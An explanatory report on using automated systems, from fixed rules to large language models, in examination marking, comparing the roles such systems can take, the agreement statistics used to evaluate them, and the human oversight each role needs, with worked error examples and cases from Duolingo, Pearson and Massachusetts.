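# Automated systems in marking: the roles they can take and the oversight each role needs

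## What does marking involve, and where can an automated system enter it?

Marking turns what a candidate wrote or said into a number that counts towards a result. Testing organisations scored multiple-choice papers with mechanical scanners from the 1930s and with optical scanners from the 1960s, according to *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* (International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers, 2022). Automated essay scoring came later. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Joanna Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, describes it as well established in two large tests: the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which universities use in graduate admissions, and the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL).

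The number of essays to be marked explains much of the appeal of automated marking. In 2012 more than 655,000 people took the GRE, according to ETS, the American organisation behind the test, and each answered two essay prompts. Someone has to recruit, train, certify and monitor the people who read those 1.3 million or so essays. An automated marking system, which can take over some of the reading, is any software that produces marks, from a fixed rule to a large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT. Software can also check the human markers' work or pick out unusual answers for them.

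### One response, from mark scheme to result

Suppose a sixteen-year-old in England is sitting a history examination, and she handwrites a page to answer a 12-mark question on why the League of Nations failed. Her answer to that one question is called a response, and it is the unit that markers mark.

Examiners wrote the question well before she saw it, along with a mark scheme, which sets out the criteria for awarding marks to a response. Americans call this a rubric or scoring guide. Some mark schemes are objective, with a single right answer for the marker to check. Others are points-based, and the marker counts how many of the listed elements the response contains. Her question will probably have a levels-based scheme, which describes each level of performance. The marker picks the description that fits best and then chooses an exact mark inside that level's range.

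Probably nobody has tried the question out on candidates. Williamson points out that English examining bodies write new papers for every session and almost never pre-test them. TIMSS (2024), the international study of mathematics and science achievement, instead puts its scoring guides through several phases of review and a small pilot. In England, examiners first apply the scheme to real answers after the examination, so standardisation matters a good deal. This is the training that teaches markers to apply the scheme consistently and in line with the principal examiner, who has the final say on how to apply it. During standardisation, examiners also refine the scheme, for instance by deciding which synonyms to accept. Under ETS's guidance, which Williamson outlines, markers study exemplar responses, including awkward ones, whose marks a group of experts has agreed. They must then pass a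 qualifying test before they begin live marking.

A marker then reads a scan of her page on a screen. Suto and Greatorex (2006, 2008) identified four strategies that markers of English examinations use. Markers match an answer against the expected one, scan the answer space for a particular element, evaluate the meaning of what the candidate wrote, or scrutinise an answer that fits the scheme badly. For the League of Nations page, the marker mainly evaluates, weighing its structure, accuracy and logic against the level descriptions. If the candidate has taken an unexpected line, the marker has to slow down and scrutinise it.

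The examining body monitors markers while they work. Online marking platforms insert seed responses, which already have an agreed mark, and supervisors compare the marker's mark with the agreed one. They also review statistics for each marker over time. A marker whose marks stray from the standard may get more training, and the examining body may discard some of the marks already given.

Double-marking every script would take too long and cost too much, so in England a second marker normally sees a response only if quality control selects it or someone queries the result. Otherwise, one person's mark becomes the mark of record, the mark that counts. American state programmes commonly have a second scorer for 10 to 20 per cent of open responses, according to *The Quest for Consistency*, by the scoring contractor Measurement Inc. Where there are two marks, the second marker ideally works blind,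 without seeing the first mark. If the marks differ by more than a set amount, the discrepancy threshold, the response goes to adjudication, in which a further and usually senior marker decides.

The examining body then adds up the marks and issues a grade. The candidate's last chance of another reading is an enquiry after results.

### Why good markers disagree

Two competent markers can apply the same scheme to the same history page and give it 8 and 9 without either being wrong. Ofqual has recognised since 2014 that there may be a range of legitimate marks where marking involves subjective judgement. An examining body can declare the principal examiner's mark definitive, but this gives the mark authority without making it correct. For this reason Williamson, following earlier work by Bramley, uses "accuracy" only for questions with an objectively right answer, and for other questions refers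 to a marker's "agreement" with the principal examiner.

Part of examiners' latitude comes from the construct, the knowledge or skill that the assessment is meant to measure. Baird and Black argued in 2013 that constructs in curriculum-based subjects are often only weakly described, and that examiners mark from values they draw from their discipline, their understanding of how people learn it and the wider culture. Long questions add to this latitude because different kinds of answer can earn the same mark. On a question worth 40 marks, one candidate may reach 25 through wide knowledge and another through strong argument.

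Markers can also disagree for bad reasons. The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* mention fatigue, overuse of the middle or the extremes of the scale, reactions to handwriting or length, and knowing the mark someone else gave.

Constrained questions leave the marker much less to judge. If the question asks which gas a plant gives off and the answer is "oxygen", the examiners did nearly all the judging when they wrote the scheme. They decided whether "oxigen" counts, and whether the chemical symbol does. The marker then only has to compare the answer with the scheme. Questions that give candidates more freedom produce answers that the examiners did not foresee, so more of the judgement falls to the marker. Short-answer questions lie in between. The marker has to recognise when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, which is usually easy for a person but was for many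 years the hard part for software.

### How software arrives at a mark

All automated marking systems work on a mathematical representation of the text, so the text has to be digital first. Most candidates in England still write by hand, so their answers would have to be converted. Handwriting recognition software that uses an LLM may replace an unusual word with a common one or correct a mistake without flagging it, and the marking system then marks text the candidate did not write.

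After that the systems diverge. Williamson describes five routes from response to mark, which she labels A to E.

Route A is a fixed rule. The software gives one mark to everyone who wrote "oxygen", or a misspelling the examiners chose to accept, and none to everyone else. People exercise judgement when they write the rule. The same response always gets the same mark, and anyone who can read the rule can explain the mark. In the first version of its policy, Ofqual (2024) gave computer-based marking of this kind, with clear marking matrices, as an example of a technical system that is not AI.

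In route B, people mark a large set of responses, and engineers choose measurable features of the text, perhaps 1,500 of them, such as the complexity of the vocabulary. A statistical model then finds the weights for those features that best reproduce the human marks. Human judgement enters through both the marks in the training set and the choice of features. Identical responses get identical marks, and an expert can trace how each feature contributed. Engineers may be tempted to include length because it predicts human marks rather well, but nobody wants to reward length itself, so including it raises agreement with human markers while moving the system away from the construct. A feature that matters a great deal to good writing but is hard to measure may also end up with hardly any weight.

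In Route C, engineers train a neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numerical weights, directly on marked responses, without the chosen features. Human judgement enters only through those marks. The output is still consistent from one run to the next, but no expert can explain how the network combined its inputs to reach a 7 rather than an 8.

Route D takes a language model such as Google's BERT, already trained on a very large amount of general text, and trains it further on marked responses. Humans again contribute through the marks, and the resulting system is again opaque. Williamson rates such systems as "not necessarily" fully consistent, though more consistent than those built by route E.

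Route E needs no marked responses for training. Someone gives a general-purpose LLM the mark scheme, perhaps with a few marked examples, and a prompt that requests a mark. Human judgement is in the scheme and the prompt, but neither becomes part of the model. The same response can get different marks on different occasions, even at settings meant to remove randomness, and the provider may update the model without announcing it. Experts also cannot explain the mark. The model will produce reasons on request, but Naismith and colleagues warned in 2023 that such rationales from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, may not reflect how the model reached the rating.

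Route E comes last on consistency and explanation, but it has a practical advantage for examinations. Building a system on marked responses typically takes thousands of them for each question, and the *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* recommend at least two human raters for each response. An English history paper that has not been pre-tested and will not be used again has no such set of marked responses, but a general-purpose model could start marking it on the day. In the essay-scoring research that Williamson reviews, however, systems built for one particular question still tend to outperform general-purpose ones.

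Some systems combine human and automated marking. In similarity-based marking, a person marks a response and the software gives the same mark to later responses that closely match it. This has worked very well for short answers whose marks depend on particular concepts.

Williamson argues that none of these systems exercises academic judgement, which she takes to be thinking about another person's thinking. Even a person who marks badly understands the sentences on the page, and Williamson sees that understanding as a fall-back under every human mark. Her argument is partly about what judgement is, so a better agreement figure would not refute it. It leaves open whether a system without this kind of judgement can give marks good enough for a particular use.

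### The places a system can take

Three published lists cover ways to combine automated and human marking, and they overlap less than one would expect. The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* name five arrangements, which the 2025 edition keeps. Williamson, Xi and Breyer also name five in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). (David Williamson, then at ETS, is not the Joanna Williamson of the Ofqual paper.) The Ofqual paper compares five models of its own. The table combines the three lists, starting with the arrangement in which the machine has the most influence on the result.

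| Role of the system | Mark of record | *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* | Williamson and colleagues | Williamson (Ofqual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole marker, no human review | The machine's mark | Yes | Yes | Not among the five models |
| Sole marker, people check a sample | The machine's mark, unless a check leads to a change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marks most responses, passes the rest to people | The machine's mark for most, a person's for the rest | Yes | No | Yes |
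| Marks every response, a person reviews every mark | The machine's mark, unless the reviewer changes it | No | No | Yes |
| Marks some assessment objectives, a person marks the others | The two parts together | No | No | Yes |
| Marks alongside a person, and the marks count together | An average, a sum or a weighted composite | Yes, in one entry with the row below | Yes, as two entries | No |
| Checks a person's mark | The person's mark, unless a large discrepancy brings in another marker | Yes, in one entry with the row above | Yes | Yes |
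| Supporting work, such as flagging unusual responses | A person's mark | No | No | Not among the five models |
| None | A person's mark | Yes | Yes | Not among the five models |

In this report, a sole marker is a person or system that gives a response its only mark, which becomes the mark of record. Routing means using a rule to send some responses to people. The rule often relies on a confidence flag, a signal that the system's own mark may be unreliable. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR hybrid scoring study* describes routing on the state's school tests, where responses with low confidence go to human scorers.

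The most important difference between the lists is how they treat two marks for one response. The *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* have a single entry for this, in which each response receives a mark from both a human and the system. That entry covers both a system whose mark makes up half the candidate's score and one whose mark never counts and is used only to catch careless markers. Williamson and colleagues separate these uses. In their quality-control arrangement, a large discrepancy between the marks sends the response to a second person. In another, the two marks carry equal weight, and the examining body averages or adds them. In a third, the human mark becomes one more feature in the statistical model, and the machine's share in the result depends on the weight given to that feature.

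Their list has neither routing nor sample checks. It goes straight from two marks for every response to the machine alone, and much of the later practice lies between the two. The Ofqual paper includes these intermediate roles but leaves out both ends of the scale. It discusses AI as a sole marker only as a hypothetical case, since Ofqual's rules did not permit it when the paper appeared in January 2026. It is also the only one of the three whose comparison includes dividing a response by assessment objective, so that software might mark the spelling and grammar of the League of Nations page while a historian marks the argument. The risk is that both reward the same quality under different names and so credit it twice.

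None of the lists includes supporting work, although the Ofqual paper mentions it elsewhere. The lists deal with who gives marks, and software can pick out an atypical response (one unlike those the system or mark scheme was prepared for) without giving a mark.

The order of the middle rows is debatable because it depends on what reviewers actually do. A reviewer who sees every machine mark nominally has more control than one who sees a few routed responses. But legal scholars have argued that if a person accepts the machine's output without challenge, the machine is in effect the decision-maker. In that case, review of every mark could belong near the top of the table.

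### Measuring agreement between two markers

Most of the evidence about automated marking consists of agreement statistics, which the following example illustrates. Suppose a person and a system each mark the same ten responses on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
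| System | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Difference | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Exact agreement is the share of responses given the same mark by both, here six out of ten, or 60 per cent. Adjacent agreement is the share on which the marks differ by one point, here 30 per cent. Some studies add the two and report the higher figure of 90 per cent "within one mark", so it is worth checking which figure a study gives. Both figures also depend on the scale. For example, two markers who toss coins will agree exactly about half the time on a one-mark question.

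Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for chance, and it penalises large differences most. First square each difference and take the average. The squares add up to 7, so the average is 0.7. Then work out what that average would be if the system's marks had nothing to do with the responses, by pairing each of the person's ten marks with each of the system's ten. Over those hundred pairs the average squared difference is 2.26. QWK is one minus the ratio of the two:

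QWK = 1 − 0.7 / 2.26 ≈ 0.69

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The squaring has a strong effect on QWK. If the system had given response 10 a mark of 3 instead of 2, exact agreement would still be 60 per cent, but QWK would rise to 0.83.

The standardised mean difference measures whether one marker is more generous overall. The person's average is 2.2 and the system's is 2.1. Dividing the gap of −0.1 by the spread of the marks (a pooled standard deviation of about 1.1) gives −0.09, so the system is very slightly harsher. Compared with the person, the system gave the weakest response one more mark and the two strongest three fewer in total, and its marks bunch between 1 and 3. This pattern barely affects the average because the gains and losses largely cancel, which is a good reason to look at the whole distribution as well.

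According to ETS, practitioners commonly accept a QWK or a correlation of 0.70 or more, a convention that goes back to Williamson and colleagues. The reasoning is that a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to about half of the variance in the scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). The system in the example falls just below this threshold. It also fails an absolute threshold that the *Guidelines for Technology Based Assessment* offer as an illustration, exact agreement of at least 70 per cent. The same guidelines also describe relative thresholds, under which the system's exact agreement with a person may be at most 5 per cent lower than that of two people with each other. The system would pass if two trained people agreed exactly on only 63 per cent of these responses. However, ten responses are far too few to judge whether the system is acceptable.

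Measured agreement also depends on which human marks the system is compared with. A single marker has quirks, so a system can disagree with that marker even when its own marks are sound. LANGUAGECERT, which offers English language tests, compared its automated writing marks with a composite of marks from trained, quality-assured markers for 2,394 test takers, who each completed two writing tasks. A composite should even out some of the markers' quirks, but LANGUAGECERT was evaluating its own system.

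Even with a good benchmark, disagreement between a person and a machine differs from disagreement between two people. Williamson reports ETS's guidance that two human markers differ because of individual habits of judgement, whereas a human and an automated mark may also differ systematically. A system that penalises spelling errors more heavily than people do will consistently mark down weak spellers, and its QWK across all candidates could still be 0.80.

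## Why does the role decide how much oversight a system needs?

Suppose the system that marks down weak spellers only checks human markers. Because of its harsh marks, some of those candidates' responses go to a second person, who confirms the first person's mark, and the examining body pays for a few unnecessary readings. If the same system is the sole marker, those candidates lose marks on every question it marks, even though its agreement with human markers is the same as before.

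Bennett and Zhang (2015) hold in *Validity and Automated Scoring* that a machine's mark needs more evidence to justify its use when it is the only mark than when it checks a person's. They also think it obvious that a machine's mark needs broader and deeper evidence when it largely determines a separately reported result than when it contributes little to a total dominated by objectively marked questions.

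Williamson and colleagues ask for more and better evidence as the machine's role grows. When a person also marks the response, that person can credit qualities the software does not measure. When the software marks alone, nobody can credit those qualities, so they want a much closer match between the features it measures and the construct. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) apply the same thinking to acceptance thresholds in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, ETS's guidance for its own tests. They would tighten the thresholds as the stakes rise and as the result depends more on the marks. They also adjust the threshold for the harm a mistake would do. For example, dismissing a good human marker does less damage than hiring a bad one, so the two decisions need different cut-offs.

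The stakes of an assessment and how much weight the machine's mark carries can vary separately. When a system marks practice essays on its own, its mark carries all the weight, but a pupil who gets an absurd mark can ignore it and write another essay the next week. In a school-leaving examination, the stakes are high whatever the examining body does, but it can choose the system's role.

The effect of a marking error depends on the system's role. If a system is one mark too harsh on a candidate in each of ten questions, she loses ten marks when it is the sole marker. She loses five if the examining body averages its marks with a person's. If the system only checks the person's marking, and a difference of one mark is too small to trigger a further reading, she loses nothing. Ten one-mark errors in random directions would typically change her total by only two or three marks, because they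 would partly cancel. Consistent errors do not cancel in this way, and consistency is one of the main attractions of automated marking.

In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that depended on the role in this way. They examined marks from GPT-4, a model OpenAI has since superseded, on a high-stakes writing assessment. Williamson reports in the Ofqual paper that they found the evidence too weak to support using GPT-4's marks in reported results, unless those marks were combined with human marks or with marks from e-rater, ETS's long-established essay-scoring engine. They wanted more evidence on whether GPT-4 would give the same mark twice, and a larger sample for comparing its marks with human marks.

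### Four claims about a machine's mark

Evidence has to support a particular claim, and people who propose automated marking do not always make clear what they are claiming. David Williamson, the 2012 framework's lead author, distinguished four such claims in 2013, and Joanna Williamson uses them in the Ofqual paper.

The most modest role is prediction, in which the system forecasts the mark a person would have given. To support this use, the examining body compares the forecasts with real human marks on responses that are new to the system and come from the candidates and kinds of question it will be used for. Nobody has to show how the system arrives at the forecast, even if no examiner would recognise its method as marking.

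A system that replicates human marking does exactly what human markers do, including their bad habits, so evidence of replication has to cover how the system marks as well as the marks it gives. Such evidence would be hard to find for most systems. The Center for Assessment, in *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, points out that machines typically do not match a response directly against the scoring rules, as human raters are presumed to do. In any case, few people want replication, since it would preserve the inconsistencies that automation might remove.

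The usual argument for combining human and machine marks is the complement claim, which holds that the machine measures some parts of the construct better than people do and other parts worse. People are typically included to make sure the whole construct is assessed, while the machine adds consistency. An examining body that makes this claim has to show which parts people and the machine each measure well, and that together they leave no important part unmeasured.

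The last claim is that the machine improves on human markers by representing the construct better, with their strengths but not their weaknesses. David Williamson treats this improvement as the ultimate goal. Human marks cannot be the final standard for this claim, because the claim is that they are worse. Support has to come from other evidence, such as how well each set of marks relates to other measures of the same skill, or experts' study of the responses that the person and the machine marked differently.

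If a system gives the same mark as a person on every one of 10,000 responses, that is very strong evidence for prediction. It does not establish replication, because different methods can produce the same marks. It counts against the other two claims, because a system that notices something people miss must sometimes give a different mark, and one without their faults must disagree with them wherever those faults affected the mark. David Williamson concluded that agreement alone can support only the claim of prediction.

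McCaffrey and colleagues caution against relying on high correlations alone, because reliable reading and mathematics scores often correlate strongly, yet nobody would use a reading test to award a mathematics grade. They also look for other evidence, such as what information the algorithm uses and whether it gives high marks to nonsense. In the 2012 framework, too, agreement with human marks is only one of several kinds of evidence. The others are how well the system fits the purpose of the test, how its marks relate to independent measures, how it performs across different tasks and test forms, and how its use affects candidates, including particular groups.

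Bennett and Zhang describe how a single agreement figure can mislead. In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition for automated essay scoring in which nine vendors' systems and 159 public entrants marked responses to eight essay questions from American state tests. The only criterion was agreement with human marks. To measure human consistency, the organisers compared one marker with another, but they compared each machine with a "resolved" score. This was the first marker's score on two questions, the sum of both markers' scores on three, and the higher of the two scores on four (they counted one question twice because it had two scales). The human and machine figures were therefore not directly comparable, but some press coverage treated human and machine marks as more or less interchangeable.

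Even a fair comparison with human marks is affected by the errors in those marks. The Center for Assessment, in *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, argues that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy in human marking. If two markers both overrate fluent but empty writing, their marks will agree with each other and with those of a system that has learned to overrate it too.

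The claim each role relies on explains much of the rule about evidence. Prediction can be enough for a checking tool, which only has to pick out marks worth a second look. Replication would be useless there, because a tool that repeated every human error would never flag one. Prediction is weak grounds for using a system as the sole marker, because there will be no human mark to test the prediction against. Bennett and Zhang recommend keeping well-trained human markers in the process unless a broad base of evidence justifies using the machine alone, mainly because people understand what they read.

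### The same machine in different roles

The figures in this example are invented. An examination produces 10,000 responses. A mark is seriously wrong if it falls outside the range that a panel of senior examiners would accept, so ordinary differences of judgement do not count. The machine gives seriously wrong marks to 5 per cent of responses, and human markers do so for 4 per cent.

| Arrangement | Readings by people | Seriously wrong marks that stand |
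|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 500 |
| Machine, with a perfect check of a random 10 per cent | 1,000 | About 450 |
| Machine, with review of every mark by people who catch 60 per cent of errors | 10,000 | 200 |
| Machine, with routing of the 20 per cent of responses that contain 60 per cent of its errors | 2,000 | About 280 |
| People alone | 10,000 | 400 |
| People, with the machine as a check | 10,860 | At most 20 |

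The sample check removes only a tenth of the errors, even though its checkers never make a mistake, because about 450 of the 500 errors are in responses they never open. Checking a random sample works well for estimating how often the machine goes wrong, but poorly for correcting its mistakes.

Reviewing every mark leaves 200 errors, half as many as people would make by marking everything themselves, and takes as many readings. The advantage depends on the assumed catch rate of 60 per cent. With a catch rate of 20 per cent, 400 errors would stand, and the examining body might as well have left the machine out. (The example also assumes that reviewers never change a sound mark into a bad one.)

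With routing, people replace the machine's marks on 2,000 responses, removing 300 of its errors. The other 200 remain, and the human markers add about 80 of their own, making about 280 wrong marks in all. That is fewer than people alone would make, for a fifth of the reading, but only if the flag picks out responses the machine is likely to have marked wrongly. If it picked responses at random, people would remove only 100 machine errors, and the total would be 480. The flagged responses may also be harder for people to mark. If human markers got 10 per cent of them wrong, the total would be 400, no better than ordinary human marking.

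In the last arrangement a person marks everything and the machine's mark never counts. If the two make errors independently, the machine is also wrong on 5 per cent of the 400 responses that people get wrong, which is 20. The other 380 human errors produce large discrepancies, as do 480 responses that the person marked correctly and the machine did not. An adjudicator therefore has 860 responses to read, more than half of them because of the machine's mistakes. At most 20 human errors go undetected, since a response that both got wrong would also be flagged if one mark was too high and the other too low.

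This row is too favourable because it assumes that adjudicators make no errors. If they erred on 4 per cent of the flagged responses, they would add about 34 wrong marks. Even so, the machine provides a second opinion with little extra human reading. Under the same assumptions, having a second human mark every response would miss at most 16 errors and bring the number of readings to 20,768.

The role affects what the examining body has to prove, as well as how much. If the machine marks alone, the body has to show that the 5 per cent figure holds for these candidates and these questions. If flagged responses are routed to people, it has to show that the flag finds the errors. If people review every response, it has to show that they catch the errors. A fairly poor machine can still be used to check human marking, provided that it does not go wrong on the same responses as people.

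### Errors that people and machines share

Assuming that the machine's errors are independent of the marker's is generous, because both may give too many marks to a long, fluent answer that says very little and too few to a correct but unfamiliar argument. Suppose that the machine's overall error rate is still 5 per cent, but that it also errs, in the same direction, on half of the responses that people mark wrongly. Then 200 human errors go undetected instead of 20, and only 200 of the 500 responses it flags contain a human error.

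McCaffrey and colleagues note that an error all markers share produces no difference between their marks. They also warn that a system trained to predict human marks will reflect the markers' biases, so it will probably share some of their errors. A general-purpose language model not trained on those marks might share fewer of them, though it can bring biases from its other training data.

Shared errors weaken the other arrangements too. A reviewer who would have made the same mistake is likely to approve it. If the 5 per cent came from a comparison with ordinary human marks, it leaves out every error that the machine and those markers shared, so the true figure could be much higher.

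In the worst case for the checking role, the machine makes the same 400 errors as the human markers and another 100 of its own. It then catches none of the human errors, which stand as they would have without the machine, and the adjudicators read 100 responses needlessly.

### Errors that fall on one group

So far the machine's errors have been spread evenly. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the responses come from candidates who write in a distinctive way, perhaps because English is their second language, and that the machine makes 300 of its 500 errors on those responses. Its overall error rate is the same, but it is now wrong on 30 per cent of that group's responses and about 2 per cent of everyone else's.

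When the system is the sole marker, it gives a seriously wrong mark to 300 of those candidates' responses. A random 10 per cent check corrects about 30 of them. The checkers will find the pattern if they break the results down by group, but if they count only the total, they will see the 50 errors in 1,000 responses that they expected. Routing helps this group only if the system has low confidence in its marks for them, and it may have high confidence in marks that are wrong.

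If the machine only checks human markers, and they err on 4 per cent of every group's responses, at most 12 of their errors in the group go unnoticed. The unfairness is milder: these candidates may wait longer for a settled mark, because nearly a third of their responses go to a further marker, against 6 per cent of other candidates' responses. The examining body should want to know about this, but it can correct it without re-marking anybody.

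Some evidence supports this concern. Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to score essays without giving it any marked examples. The gap between its marks and human marks varied across racial and ethnic groups, and the researchers could not determine which aspects of the writing caused this. The model was better at predicting a writer's ethnicity than the essay's score.

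Human markers have prejudices too, but McCaffrey and colleagues note that if an examining body assigns responses to markers at random, differences between markers can line up with candidates' characteristics only by chance. A single automated system that marks every response lacks this protection. This difference may also matter to the public. Newton, whom Williamson cites, observed in 2023 that people tolerate random error in examinations better than bias, which undermines the reason for having examinations.

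### A system that changes

The 5 per cent error rate was measured at some earlier date. Suppose the provider updates the model halfway through marking and the error rate for the remaining 5,000 responses jumps to 15 per cent. If the system is the sole marker, it now leaves 1,000 wrong marks instead of 500, and with no human marks for comparison, the examining body may not notice until candidates complain. A running 10 per cent check would find about 75 errors in the second half, compared with 25 in the first. If the system instead checks human markers, and its errors are independent of theirs, it would flag 430 responses in the first half and 890 in the second. The adjudicators would certainly notice the increase, and at most 40 human errors would go undetected over the whole session.

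Even a deliberate change can have unexpected effects. In a 2024 study that Williamson cites, Tate and colleagues lowered the setting that controls a model's randomness, expecting more consistent marks. For some models and some groups of candidates, the marks became more variable.

A system's role can also change how candidates write. Williamson and colleagues thought it very likely that people would write differently if they knew a machine would mark their work, putting their effort into whatever it could measure. They complained that researchers had largely ignored this. A trial in which candidates expect a human reader may therefore be a poor guide to how the same system would perform as sole marker, and a figure of 5 per cent in the trial could be different in the live examination.

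### What remains when the system fails

Suppose a faulty machine gives every response 6 marks out of 12. If it is checking human markers, the adjudicators will soon notice that it is sending them strong and weak responses that were already marked correctly, and someone will switch it off. If the machine is the sole marker, every candidate gets 6, and there is no other mark on file to compare it with.

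When the checking tool fails, ordinary human marking remains, with its 400 errors. The examining body can rely on that fallback only if it has kept its ordinary controls. If it stopped using seed responses or cut back supervision when the tool arrived, its markers may be getting more than 4 per cent of responses wrong. An adjudicator who trusts the tool too much can also do harm by replacing a sound human mark with the machine's bad one.

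When an automated system that marks alone fails, people have to produce the missing marks. Williamson asks whether a single inappropriate mark that nobody can explain would oblige the examining body to re-mark every response. If the body can find the cause, it might re-mark only the affected responses, but those candidates' work would then have been judged on slightly different criteria from everyone else's. Either way, it needs trained markers who know the mark scheme and are available within a narrow marking season. Williamson also warns that widespread automation could leave fewer teachers working as examiners, so the longer a system had been marking alone, the fewer people there might be to take over.

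## What must be in place when the machine's mark stands and people check only a sample?

In some English-language tests and American school tests, the machine's mark already stands for most candidates. One is the online Duolingo English Test, which more than 5,900 academic programmes in over 100 countries accept, according to Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test*, the July 2025 edition of its technical manual. Some of the test's 13 task types have fixed answers. In others, candidates speak or write at length, and AI scores their responses, according to Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026).

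Naismith and colleagues use "human-in-the-loop" for any human involvement in building and managing AI systems, so the term does not necessarily mean that a person reads each essay. Duolingo explains that proctors review every spoken response, but they check for a good-faith effort rather than mark the response.

Much of the supervision is statistical. Duolingo (2024) describes an in-house dashboard that reports daily on statistics relevant to the test's validity. It tracks trends and seasonal patterns in the scores and alerts the company's psychometricians, who specialise in the statistics of testing, to what Duolingo calls atypical changes. If the average writing score dropped sharply one day, the psychometricians would want to know whether the mix of candidates had changed, some new questions were too hard or the scoring software had gone wrong. Such monitoring can catch a fault that affects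 many candidates at once. It is much less likely to catch a fault present since launch, because nothing changes, or errors that raise some marks and lower others. Williamson asks how far such monitoring counts as human review and leaves the question open.

Pearson's PTE Academic, another English test, dates from 2009. For years software marked the extended answers, and people scored only anomalous ones. Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners* now describes a test that combines automated scoring with human assessment on certain tasks. Arno, a test-preparation company and so not the best authority, says that people have marked the content of answers to seven question types since 2025.

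Massachusetts uses two arrangements for scoring essays in its state school tests, the MCAS. In grades 3 to 8, the computer gives the first score and trained people check its scoring on 10 per cent of responses, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department (DESE). In grade 10, a person and the computer both score every essay.

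### The case for letting the mark stand

Massachusetts DESE (2019) told the state's education board that automated scoring could get results to pupils, parents and schools sooner. For a test that runs all year, it also means the organisation doesn't have to keep enough raters on duty around the clock. Duolingo makes a related argument about cost and access. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, could not book an English test in Guatemala when he was applying to American universities, so his family spent more than $1,200 to fly him to El Salvador for one. Offering the test online removes the need for such a flight, and automated marking makes it easier to offer the test to anyone at any hour.

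Machine marking with sample checks may save less than it appears to. Casabianca and colleagues, whom Williamson cites, found that it takes little effort to get marks from a general-purpose model, but that validating them well enough to justify their use is slow and expensive.

The argument from consistency is that software does not get tired or mark more harshly one week than the next. Pearson reports correlations between human and machine scores of 0.88 for writing, on more than 50,000 responses, and 0.96 for speaking, on more than 400,000. Pearson (2018) had earlier reported that, on responses that were new to the machine, the gap between a human and a machine score was usually smaller than the gap between two human scores. These are the company's own figures, and the correlations would be the same if the machine gave every candidate two points too few.

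Pearson has also claimed more than its figures support. *How do you know PTE Academic's computer marking works?* describes the computer as behaving like an expert examiner but "without any possible bias". A consistent system can still be biased, for example if it always marks down weak spellers.

### Before the first live mark

Validation has to use the questions and candidates that the system will face. Bennett and Zhang (2015) argued that nobody can validate a scoring engine in general, since it may perform well on one kind of task or population and badly on another. Schneider and colleagues (2023) want a fresh accuracy check for each examination, even after a good result on a large test set, because questions vary so much. They admit that this requires people to mark some answers to every new question, which they call a "major hurdle".

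This requirement is easier to meet for a language test. Pearson tries out every question in its bank before using it, and the same kinds of task recur. In Massachusetts, trained people first score thousands of essays, which go into the system, and the state then tests the system on further essays that people have scored. An English examining body with a new history paper could do something similar only after the examination, by having people mark an early batch of scripts before the software marked the rest. That would take days out of a short marking season, but without it the body would be relying on evidence about other questions.

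A good average result is little evidence of how well the machine marks unusual responses. If one response in a thousand is highly original, a validation set of 1,000 will contain about one of them. Someone therefore has to assemble a separate set of unusual responses, including answers that are off topic, very short, repetitive or correct in an unexpected way. Lottridge and colleagues found in 2023 that scoring engines built on BERT, which is itself now old, were easier to mislead than an even older feature-based engine. The BERT engines gave undeserved marks to off-topic essays, essays with the words shuffled and nonsense in elaborate language.

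Tests of this kind should also cover the machine's output. Johnson and Zhang (2024) warned that a generative model may return something that is not a number, such as a punctuation mark, where the score should be. A marking system needs a rule for such cases, and that rule should not be to give a zero. Some zeros are deliberate, as in PTE Academic, where an essay of fewer than 120 words or on a completely different topic gets no points for anything else. An examining body with rules like these has to test them as carefully as the marking itself.

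All this evidence applies only to the version of the system that was validated, and an update from the provider replaces that version. An examining body that relies on a general-purpose model therefore needs a contract that fixes the version for the whole marking session, and it has to keep its own prompt and settings fixed too. It can then re-run the same few hundred marked responses every morning and compare the results with the previous day's. Any difference would be a warning with a rule-based or feature-based system, but a generative model's results vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the body has to measure that normal variation first.

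But marking software cannot stay fixed for ever. Duolingo's 2023 presentation *Cutting edge quality assurance* lists new methods for scoring speech and writing among the company's routine improvements, and Pearson keeps updating its software as candidates learn new tricks. A test that runs all year has no natural break for these updates. It is sensible to run the old and new versions on the same responses before switching, and to compare the marks both overall and for each group of candidates.

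### What a random sample can find

Return to the invented examination with 10,000 responses, and suppose that people check 1,000 of them at random and find 50 seriously wrong marks. The best estimate of the machine's error rate is 5 per cent, but a different thousand might have contained 42 errors, or 57. The usual 95 per cent interval allows for this:

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.0135

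The true rate is therefore probably between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent, or 360 to 640 wrong marks in the whole examination. (If the body repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 such intervals would contain the true rate.) The checkers can correct the 50 they found.

The width of the interval depends on how many responses people check, and hardly at all on their share of the total. A thousand checks would give nearly the same precision for 750,000 responses as for 10,000. Setting the sample at "10 per cent" is therefore odd, because that may be far more than a large examination needs for an overall estimate and far too little for a small one. To halve the width, the body must check four times as many responses.

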